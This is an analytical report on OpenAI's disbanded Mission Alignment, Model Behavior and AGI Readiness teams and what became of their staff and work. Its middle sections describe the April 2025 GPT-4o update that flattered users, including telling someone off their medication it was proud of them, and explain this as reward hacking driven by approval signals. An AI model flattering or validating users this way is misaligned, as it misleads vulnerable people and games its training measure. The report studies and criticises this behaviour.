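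Some evidence links the team to alignment research. Achiam was a safety researcher by training, and his interest in risks that present frameworks don't cover overlaps with the concerns of alignment researchers. At the 2025 event, Cone thanked Forum members for advising OpenAI and evaluating its models, then told them that Achiam's team led much of the work they had taken part in. She may have meant the evaluations, which would give the team some role in testing models, but she could equally have meant the meetings with philanthropists and academics she had just described. Even if she meant the evaluations, arranging for outsiders to test a model is different from finding ways to align it.

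Mission Alignment's work was therefore adjacent to AI alignment. When OpenAI closed the team, it also ended the post responsible for making sure the whole company followed its mission.

### The team's position in the company

Mission Alignment started with an excellent reporting line, because Achiam answered to the chief executive, as the heads of research did, and so did not depend on a manager with a model to deliver. It is unclear whether this was still true in 2025. According to 秦, he worked closely with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, on government policies that would suit the mission. This does not establish that Lehane was ever his manager.

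OpenAI described Mission Alignment as serving employees and the public, an unusually wide audience. Brundage had advised executives and the board. A wide audience can help a team change a culture, but employees who attend a talk about the mission don't have to do anything afterwards, whereas a board that receives a warning at least has to decide whether to act on it.

The evidence that the team could delay a release is weak. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, wrote that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist. This would mean that he had held that right as head of Mission Alignment, but the article gives no source for the claim. Neither Altman's sentence about the job nor Achiam's official biography mentions such a right. When Achiam explained the restructuring, he said that the board's committee had final authority over releases.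 A right of review may have existed in private, but it would be surprising for OpenAI to leave it out of every public description of a team that it wanted people to associate with its mission.

Achiam could speak in public. Besides the Forum events, he gave a talk on the challenges of AI at The Curve conference in 2025. It is not known whether OpenAI reviewed what he said or wrote. His public statements about the company were supportive, so they don't show how free he would have been to criticise it.

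On this evidence, the team had good access to the company's leadership but no known power to compel anyone. It had to rely on persuasion, so the chief executive's support mattered more to it than to a team whose tests every model must pass.

### From a team to a chief futurist

After Platformer revealed the team's closure in February 2026, a spokesperson said its members were doing similar work in different roles but did not say which, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

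At this point the company called the team "a support function", a more modest description than Altman's in 2024. He had described someone who has to get all the pieces and the culture right, which would involve finding what is wrong and changing it. A support function can do its whole job by explaining other people's decisions. The team's role may have shrunk, or Altman may have overstated it on a difficult day. Most of the team's known work was explanation and outreach, which fits the smaller role.

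OpenAI did not say why it closed the team when it did. The team may have had less to do after the restructuring, which was completed only about three months earlier. Its work on culture, however, did not end with the restructuring. Seven people who take their concern for the mission into seven different groups may influence more everyday decisions than they did together. But each then has other duties, and none is responsible for noticing when decisions that look sensible within each group add up to the company drifting from its purpose.

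吕 saw the change as a demotion that moved Achiam to a post without real power and removed him from front-line control of product safety. The point about product safety depends on the unsupported claim about launch reviews. The loss of power is more plausible, because Achiam gave up a team and a company-wide remit for an office of two people.

Achiam announced the new role in an OpenAI newsletter. His goal was to support the mission by studying how the world would change in response to "AI, AGI, and beyond". His colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. They planned to look for problems early enough for policymakers and scientists to act, and for benefits that people could bring about sooner if they knew of them.

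At the Forum later that month, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental". He divided AI's effects into four areas: society, the economy, science and security. He hoped he and Pruet would publish something about one of these areas every two weeks. He said he spent the rest of a good week reading, talking to experts and people outside the industry, and joining discussions within OpenAI about how its technology would appear in the world, where he would give his "two cents" and argue for the public interest. This suggests he kept some informal influence, but a company can easily disregard opinions offered this way.

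One of Achiam's main subjects was test-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while it works on an answer. A model that can think for longer usually gives a better answer to a hard question. He compared this to chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks five ahead. If governments come to rely on AI for strategic advice, a country with far more computing power could plan better than its rivals. The rivals would want to catch up, and might feel threatened if they couldn't. He thought this problem needed the kind of rigorous study that strategists gave to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, including ways for countries to back down from a crisis.

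Achiam's first paper as chief futurist was also about international security. He wrote it with Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and others at OpenAI. In the same newsletter, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised its argument that experts disagree so widely about how quickly AI will improve that the uncertainty is itself a danger, because it makes governments more likely to misjudge one another. Baker added that a government that waited for better evidence could fall behind competitors who were already learning by using the technology.

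This work continued Achiam's earlier interest in security and resembles what Brundage had called the world's readiness for AGI. It has much less to do with OpenAI's own conduct. Even an excellent paper on how states might misjudge each other may contain no advice on whether the company should launch a product.

### Achiam's departure

Achiam held the new post for less than six months. By April 2026 he had appeared with Altman in a discussion about the future of AI, shown in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). In early July he announced that he would leave on July 24, after nearly nine years at the company.

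秦 reported that he gave no particular reason. He had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He wrote that the world now knew part of the secret about what AI could become, so he could also pursue the mission outside a frontier lab. He was optimistic about a future of peace and plenty, in which people would be embarrassed that they had ever aimed as low as meeting everyone's basic needs. He ended with a dedication to safe AGI.

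Brundage had also said that he could do more from outside, but he had explained at length the problems with working inside OpenAI, including the limits on publishing. Achiam made no such complaint. 吕 presented Achiam's exit as part of a loss of safety-minded staff, and cited unnamed people in the industry who thought that competition and preparations for a stock market listing were eroding OpenAI's early ideals. In August, Axios listed Achiam among several departures from the company's safety and alignment teams, including the heads of safety systems and ethics. So many exits in one summer are a reason to look for a common cause, but Achiam did not identify one in public.

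OpenAI had not named a new chief futurist when Achiam announced his departure. That same month it set up Strategic Futures, a small policy team under Dean Ball. According to Hyperdimensional, the team's subjects include catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market and relations between AI companies and governments. The team also works on how OpenAI governs itself, which brings it closer to Achiam's original remit than the chief futurist's office was.

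## What did the Model Behavior team do, and why was it merged?

The Model Behavior team, led by Joanne Jang, influenced how ChatGPT talks to its users, whereas Mission Alignment tried to influence OpenAI's own decisions. More is known about Model Behavior's work than about that of the other two teams, mostly because OpenAI gave an unusually detailed explanation of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025.

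*Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) describes model behaviour as covering tone, personality, the length of replies and similar qualities. A model learns these from data rather than having engineers program them directly, so OpenAI has to shape them through training and then check whether the training worked.

### The Model Spec

The process starts with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024, based partly on guidance that its staff already used. The draft was meant for the researchers and trainers who use people's ratings in post-training.

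Much of the Spec deals with conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from the people who use those products. In one 2024 example, a developer has set up a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the user. The October 2025 version has a small set of fixed rules that override everyone's instructions, most of them against serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). Many questions of style have the lowest priority, so even a hint from the user can change them. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted swearing.

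OpenAI added guidance on flattery to the February 2025 version in response to criticism that its models were too agreeable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. A model that is asked to criticise someone's work should act as "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. The October version gives the example of a user who shows the assistant a one-sentence definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems kind of bad. A reply that calls the definition great and says it needs no changes is sycophantic. Feedback must be true and useful, so a negative reply also breaks the rule if it agrees that the definition is lacking but doesn't say how to improve it. An acceptable reply calls the definition short and accurate, then lists what a longer one could add.

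OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is mainly for people, not models. Users can check whether odd behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and testers get a list of things to measure. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. If the process was similar in 2025, the Model Behavior team did not control the Spec alone at that time.

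The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, but the models can fall short of it for longer. Training may accidentally teach something the Spec forbids, and training can't cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

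### From a rule to a reply

A rule against empty praise has no effect on a model until the model is trained to follow it. Another example from the Spec helps show how that training could work. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fries and a McFlurry in a hotel room at 10:30 p.m. The haiku doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. A poor reply only praises the poem, while a good one compliments the odd detail, suggests adding something sensory, such as the hum of the air conditioning, and mentions the syllable count.

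Example answers teach the model a general manner, but nobody can write one for every request, so OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's practice replies with several reward signals at once. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

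The weight given to each signal matters as much as what the signal measures. If correctness has a high weight and popularity a low one, the model learns to mention the syllables even though this annoys some poets. An engineer can reverse that behavior by raising the weight on popularity, without anyone changing the Spec.

OpenAI repeats this process often. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model, focused on personality and helpfulness. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result.

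In spring 2025 the evaluation had several parts. Staff ran what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experts talked with the model at length to judge how it felt to use, which was known internally as a "vibe check". Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, and a failure could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people who still had the old version.

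| Step | What happens | Model Behavior's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants | Jang planned to put research findings into the Spec |
| Example answers | The model learns to imitate good replies | Choices about tone and boundaries |
| Reinforcement learning | The model learns to write replies that score well | Choices about what to reinforce, but no known control of the final weights |
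| Offline evaluations | Staff run fixed sets of questions | Jang planned more tests of emotional effects |
| Expert testing | People judge how the model feels to use | Ran the vibe check |
| User trial | A small number of users try the model | None known |

The vibe check is the best documented of these tasks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They also reported that the team had helped over the years to change ChatGPT's tone from cautious and robotic to warm, empathetic and friendly.

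Jang wrote about the earlier steps in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She thought how "alive" a model feels depends largely on post-training decisions about examples, tone and boundaries. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying that it had an inner life. It could answer "how are you" by saying it was doing well, because constant reminders that it had no feelings would be tiresome. But it should not have an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these could confuse users or make them dependent on it.

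In the same essay, Jang distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to its users. She thought science could not settle whether a model is conscious without a clear test. Social scientists can study how conscious a model seems, though, and OpenAI gave this priority because it directly affects people's wellbeing. She admitted that the models did not yet follow the Spec, because they often just answered no when asked if they were conscious instead of treating the question as open.

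Her job also included deciding what models should refuse to do. In March 2025 she explained why OpenAI was relaxing its rules for generating images. The company would replace blanket refusals on sensitive subjects with a narrower focus on preventing real harm, partly because she thought staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. The programmer Simon Willison quoted her explanation with approval on his weblog (Willison, 2025).

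### Why rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she wants to spend her $40,000 in savings on a café that serves only soggy cereal. She has no evidence that anybody wants to eat there, and she asks it to tell her the plan is brilliant.

The Spec lets users change many of the model's defaults, so the model could write her a cheerful speech for the opening night. But if she is still deciding whether to spend the money, the model should briefly point out that the plan may work against her long-term goals and leave the decision to her. A good reply might call the idea funny and memorable, mention that she hasn't yet found any customers, and suggest a market stall for one weekend before she signs a lease, whereas a flattering reply would call her a visionary and tell her to sign.

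Imagine that training uses two signals, each scored from 0 to 1. A quality score, based on how well the reply serves the woman's interests, gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. An approval score, based on how often users click the thumbs-up button, gives the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total that depends on approval, then

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

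When approval makes up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.50. At 50% they tie, and at 60% the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62. Changing the weight on approval reverses which reply the training favors, even though the replies and people's opinions of them stay the same.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the preferred replies have in common, which may be a general habit of agreeing with the user. A model that learns this habit partly from conversations about business plans can then also agree with someone who has stopped taking medication, even without any intention to deceive.

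Timing makes the problem worse because the woman clicks the button while she feels encouraged, not a year later when the café has closed. OpenAI could try to measure satisfaction over a longer period, but the results would come later and be harder to connect to any one reply.

Some of this is a matter of style, such as how many exclamation marks the model uses. It is also an alignment problem, because the woman wants to keep her savings or build a profitable business, while training has taught the model to win her approval. Approval is a useful training signal because people usually approve of answers that help them get what they want. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) calls this sycophancy reward hacking, meaning that a system exploits a flaw in the measure of its success. The brief also cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict people's preferences often favoured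 a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

Flattery becomes more dangerous when people can't check the answer. Most people can see that soggy cereal is a doubtful product. But someone who asks a model to review a long mathematical proof may not be able to tell whether the praise is deserved, and will rate the reply highly either way. If developers train later models on such ratings, those models will learn to please the user even when the proof is wrong.

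Warmth doesn't require flattery, since a friend can be kind about a business idea and still mention that it has no customers. But OpenAI can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the kindness or the agreement.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Staff called it HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers had produced many candidates and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. In a user trial, people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it every day.

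Other users disliked the update at once. When one mockingly asked about a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying reports. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

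OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, described several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked helpful when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI initially thought that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy.

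One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, more simply, that staff had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, partly blamed the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Feedback is the best-supported explanation, but it may not be the only one.

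The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had written a rule against it two months earlier. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, including emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

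The user trial also had positive results, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the new reward signal had trained it to achieve. A model that flatters people should do well in such a trial, and better results make people less likely to notice the flattery.

Only the experts had doubts, and in OpenAI's account some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior told The New York Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

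The two accounts are compatible if the team discussed sycophancy informally but it never became a formal objection. They still give different impressions of how clear the warning was. OpenAI had reason to make it sound vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse, and the employees had reason to show that they had been right.

OpenAI then had to choose between its measurements and what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe check. OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about the testers' impressions, because a company that stopped for every vague concern would release very little. But repeating the vibe check with sycophancy in mind would have taken days,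 and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system message late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the previous version, from late March, which staff called GG and OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

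The harm done by the flattery is hard to measure. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, and it is unclear how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Still, they explain why OpenAI came to treat flattery as a safety issue.

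### What OpenAI promised

Most importantly, OpenAI promised to formally consider behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch. OpenAI did not name the people who would approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

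The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to give more weight to expert testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities.

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Some of the promises later had visible results. By that autumn, customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky", and in March 2026 OpenAI listed sycophancy among the subjects of its targeted tests. The rule about blocking launches is the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI can stop a launch without the public knowing.

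Other companies had not solved sycophancy either. Anthropic found that its own model, Claude, showed sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures Willison quoted in May 2026.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, which it called its "best AI system yet" (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems and giving advice suited to them, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

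Some users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Probably few of them wanted a chatbot that would support a delusion. But users can't easily tell whether a model has stopped agreeing with everything or stopped being kind, and OpenAI may have made GPT-5 both less sycophantic and less warm.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

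Within four months, OpenAI had received complaints both that ChatGPT was too warm and that it was too cold. The company had already admitted in April that one default personality could not suit everyone. Letting people choose a personality solves part of the problem, but someone who is losing touch with reality may well choose the most agreeable one. OpenAI still has to decide what limits to set on each personality.

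### Chen's memo

Later that month Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that Model Behavior would join Post Training and report to that group's leader, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch, which had seen the memo, first reported the move in early September, and TechBriefly's account follows its report. Chen said the move was meant to bring the team's work closer to core model development. As reported, he did not criticise the team or link the decision to the events of April. Jang left the team to start OAI Labs, a small group to invent and test new ways for people to work with AI.

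Model Behavior was already a research group, so the merger was a smaller change than moving an outside safety team into research would have been. No public account names the manager Jang reported to before August. The researchers went from a leader who focused only on model behaviour to one responsible for all of post-training.

The team had advised mainly the engineers and managers who prepared ChatGPT's updates. They were a narrower audience than the executives and board Brundage had advised, but they could act on the advice within days. The team also had a fixed place in the launch process, which neither AGI Readiness nor Mission Alignment is known to have had. The events of April showed that the team could object to a launch but not delay it.

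Until she left, Jang was the best-known public voice on model behavior, and she could speak under her own name. She published essays, and after the April update she answered questions on Reddit, where she conceded that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. She mostly explained the company's policy and did not argue against it, so it is unclear how much open disagreement OpenAI would have allowed. There is no sign that the other members of the team published independently.

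### Closer to the training

The April episode is a good argument for Chen's decision. The flattery came from the mix of reward signals, but the vibe check came after engineers had combined their changes and chosen the version they preferred. By then the testers could only recommend that OpenAI stop the launch. If the same people had worked in post-training, they might have seen the new signal before it went into the mix and asked for a test of whether it made the model more agreeable. Changing a signal's weight at that stage is much easier than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

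It also helps if the people who judge a model's manner know what caused it. When a chart shows that users prefer a model, a tester who can point to a particular reward signal, and to 50 conversations in which that signal made the model worse, is harder to overrule than one who can only say that the model "felt" off.

The worry is that the people who judge the model's behaviour now report to someone whose job is to improve its performance. A chatbot's performance includes how much users like it, and that measure misled OpenAI in April. Suppose a researcher thinks the next update flatters people, but users in the trial love it. Before the merger, Jang could take that objection to the leaders of ChatGPT as the head of her own team. Now the objection goes first to Schwarzer, whose group produced the update, and he may settle the matter before anyone else hears of it.

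But Model Behavior was a separate team with its own leader in April and still lost the argument, evidently because its judgement counted for less than the measurements. The promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch addresses this weakness more directly than any reorganisation. The merger probably does little harm, and may prevent some problems from arising, if people outside Post Training apply that rule. But if Post Training applies it to its own models, the group is checking itself, and the merger has removed the colleagues best placed to disagree.

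The incentives that favoured HH persisted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an attached memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

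In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. More daily users would not break that commitment if people came back because ChatGPT was useful. But HH had also done well on daily use, and that figure alone does not show whether people return for help or for praise. The pressure to raise daily use came from the product side of the company and would have reached Model Behavior whichever part of the company it was in.

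After the merger, OpenAI still wanted people with the skill behind the vibe check. *Agent Post-Training Personality*, a 2026 OpenAI job advertisement, describes a role for people who can explain why one response feels thoughtful and another does not. The role is in post-training, where they can act on that judgement early, but the advertisement doesn't mention any power to stop a launch.

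## Where did the people and the work go?

OpenAI's search for personality researchers shows that closing a team need not end its work. Some of the three teams' tasks continued elsewhere in the company much as before, and others changed when they moved. People who left OpenAI took a few tasks with them, and some tasks have no public trace.

Work can change even when the same person continues it. Suppose an economist at an AI company studies 200 businesses that bought its software and finds that they hired 15% fewer trainees the following year. Her team then closes, and she takes her research to the department that deals with governments. Her new manager needs proposals, so he may ask her how to help the trainees before she has checked whether the same thing happens at another 200 businesses.

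The old team judged her by whether her forecasts came true. The new department counts how many officials use her reports, which gives her a reason to choose subjects that officials already ask about. She also now writes public reports instead of private memos to the board, so she usually can't name customers or include a worrying guess.

New publication rules can distort the results most, because a company applies them after it knows the results. If a researcher finishes five studies and the company releases only the three with favorable findings, readers get the wrong impression even though every published figure is correct.

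### Economic research under a chief economist

Economic Research is the easiest part of AGI Readiness to follow. It moved to Ronnie Chatterji in October 2024, kept its name and was still publishing in 2026. The team writes in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* that it spends most of its time on reports, papers and data analysis, and on sharing what it learns. Chatterji has been recruiting people who can adapt when a new subject suddenly becomes important, according to AskFuzz's summary of a Business Insider report.

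OpenAI's economic research now focuses more on the present. *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, an OpenAI job advertisement from when this research was tied to Policy Research, called AGI "a potential source of economic disruption" and mentioned tools to predict the effects of future systems. *The AI jobs transition framework*, a 2026 OpenAI report, describes the company's role as finding economic changes that are already happening and sharing the data widely. A minister planning next year's training budget would probably prefer the newer approach, but figures about today's chatbot are less help in preparing for systems that do not exist yet, as Brundage's team had tried to do.

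The economists can use OpenAI's internal usage data, whereas outside researchers have to ask people whether they use ChatGPT at work. *How Will AI Change Our Jobs?* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's new Economic Research Exchange, cites figures produced with the team showing that about a quarter of weekly users of ChatGPT's business version work in information technology, and a fifth do professional, scientific or technical work. Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on the team, spoke about such data at an OpenAI Forum event in April 2026.

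Richmond also wrote a study of which jobs are at risk. According to Morningstar, he classed 18% of US jobs as being at "relatively higher risk" of disappearing in the near term, but found that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to grow in number than to be lost outright. Chatterji wrote in an introduction that a job's exposure to AI is "too blunt a measure" to predict disruption by itself. For example, an accountant may keep her job even if a model can do many of her tasks.

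Morningstar wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk and presented the study as an answer to gloomier forecasts. The United States has about 160 million workers, so the same result could have produced a headline about nearly 30 million threatened jobs. OpenAI warns in its report against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects, but because it sells AI, it has an interest in people remembering the first warning.

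### The dispute over advocacy

Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what it could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which follows an investigation by WIRED. WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

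An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team to WIRED, saying it did rigorous work and studied possible disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that a company bringing AI into the world is also responsible for building solutions.

Kwon's answer supports part of the complaint, because a team that has to help with solutions is no longer doing only research. Chatterji's job involves the same mixture. In October 2025, a month after Cunningham left, OpenAI (2025) published a policy paper with an opening text signed by Chatterji, who called for more research into how people use AI. Later in the paper, OpenAI argued that access to AI, which it sells, should be a right. Economists whose manager signs part of such a paper may hesitate to start a study that could embarrass the company, even if nobody ever blocks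 one.

The stronger accusation, that OpenAI censors its research to play down the harm AI does, has less support. The reported complaints describe a more general pressure, not a finished study that the company refused to release, which would be the best evidence. OpenAI has also published proposals that would make little sense if it wanted everyone to believe jobs were safe. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, the proposals include trials of a four-day week and safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes a set level.

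The research therefore continued, but it now supports OpenAI's policy programme as well as informing the company. Some of it also happens elsewhere. Cunningham still models AI's economic effects, and Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* mentions his calculations when discussing a scenario in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a separate programme, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which studies who gains from AI and invites the public to report changes in their working lives. The Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the company's chatbot sales.

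### Red teaming, policy research and the board

Red teaming and system cards had become part of how OpenAI releases models, so they could continue without the team that started them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card and reported 5,000 hours of red teaming with partners that included American and British government institutes. Some experienced people have since left. Sandhini Agarwal, who helped write the red teaming paper and the paper on AI agents, led safety teams at OpenAI before leaving in July 2026, Axios reported.

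No single team took over AGI Readiness's policy research. Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team covers some of the same subjects, but OpenAI created it 21 months after closing AGI Readiness. In March 2026 OpenAI also described a line of work called "AI resilience", which aims to help society benefit from AI while limiting disruption. This is close to what Brundage meant by the world's readiness. Rosie Campbell left because she saw no place for her research, so part of the old agenda probably ended with the team.

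Nobody is publicly known to have taken over from Brundage in advising the board. The advice was private, so he may have an undisclosed successor. The directors could also get the same information from several managers, but each manager has a department to defend, whereas Brundage's job was to look for gaps across the whole company.

The "levels of AI" paper was unfinished when he left. To publish it jointly, he and OpenAI would have to agree on how close the company was to AGI, which is harder to settle from outside than within a team.

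### Brundage and outside auditing

Brundage is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Lawfare's short biography, *Miles Brundage*. He was already interested in verification in 2024, when he wrote in his post about leaving OpenAI that he wanted to find out how companies could prove their systems were safe without giving away valuable or dangerous secrets. He compared this to arms control, where countries find it hard to show that they are keeping an agreement without exposing sensitive information.

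An outside auditor might stop two rival companies from cutting their testing short out of suspicion of each other. If both show the auditor their records, it can confirm to each that the other finished its tests, without either revealing anything about its model to the other. But the auditor has to see the real records, and a company can refuse unless a law or contract requires it to cooperate.

Brundage expected to know less about the newest systems after leaving the industry, but to be able to share his findings much faster. OpenAI told Quartz at the time that it was "excited to learn from his work", and its 2026 policy proposals call for stronger auditing markets and incident reporting. The company at least supports the general idea of outside checks, though supporting an auditing market is a much smaller commitment than letting an auditor see its records.

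### Mission Alignment's members and the futurist's work

The members of Mission Alignment are the hardest to trace. OpenAI said they were doing similar work, a statement that *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* also reports. This may be true, but it can't be checked without a name or a team. "Similar work" could also cover a large change, such as going from meeting charities full time to doing so one afternoon a week.

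Achiam testified during Musk's lawsuit that his work as chief futurist was his "best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", as *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* records. When he announced his departure, OpenAI had not said whether the post would continue, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report.

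Several of his subjects passed in effect to Strategic Futures, which combines them with work on OpenAI's own governance.

### Personality work in post-training

By June 2026 OpenAI had a Personality team inside Agent Post-Training, the group that trains the models behind its agents. That month it advertised a job on the team, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. A later version of the advertisement has almost the same text but lists $380,000 to $500,000. Given this pay, OpenAI's reason for merging Model Behavior was clearly not that it considered the skill unimportant.

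Work on personality now covers more than it did when Jang's team made ChatGPT warmer. In both advertisements, personality includes whether an agent understands what the user is trying to do, asks useful questions, disagrees honestly and takes the initiative at the right moment. These qualities matter more when a model can act as well as talk, because an agent with poor judgement might send a tactless email that a chatbot could only draft.

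The new team also has explicit measures of success. Its researchers study which behaviours lead to "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes". Continued use can conflict with successful outcomes. Suppose a man asks two agents to sort 200 receipts for his tax return. One finishes in an hour, and he doesn't open it again until the following year. The other sorts 30 a day, so he comes back every day for a week. The second agent gets seven times as many days of use, although the first achieved the better outcome.

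OpenAI made a similar mistake with HH, the April 2025 version of ChatGPT that flattered people and led them to return more often. Listing successful outcomes alongside continued use should help, as should asking for honesty in disagreements. But the resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each measure gets, which the advertisement doesn't state.

Other researchers in the same group work on behaviour for software developers and expert users. They help decide which fixes to a model's behaviour are ready for a major training run, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, API & Power-Users*. Model Behavior's testers had no say that early, but these researchers serve people who build products on OpenAI's models. In this work, good behaviour largely means completing long tasks and using tools reliably.

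### The managers who left

In August 2025, Mark Chen announced that Joanne Jang's researchers would move under Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training, to bring them closer to model development. By July 2026, both Schwarzer and Jang, who had built the team, had left OpenAI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

There is no public sign of what became of OAI Labs after Jang left. The group may have closed, or its ideas may have gone into products without credit.

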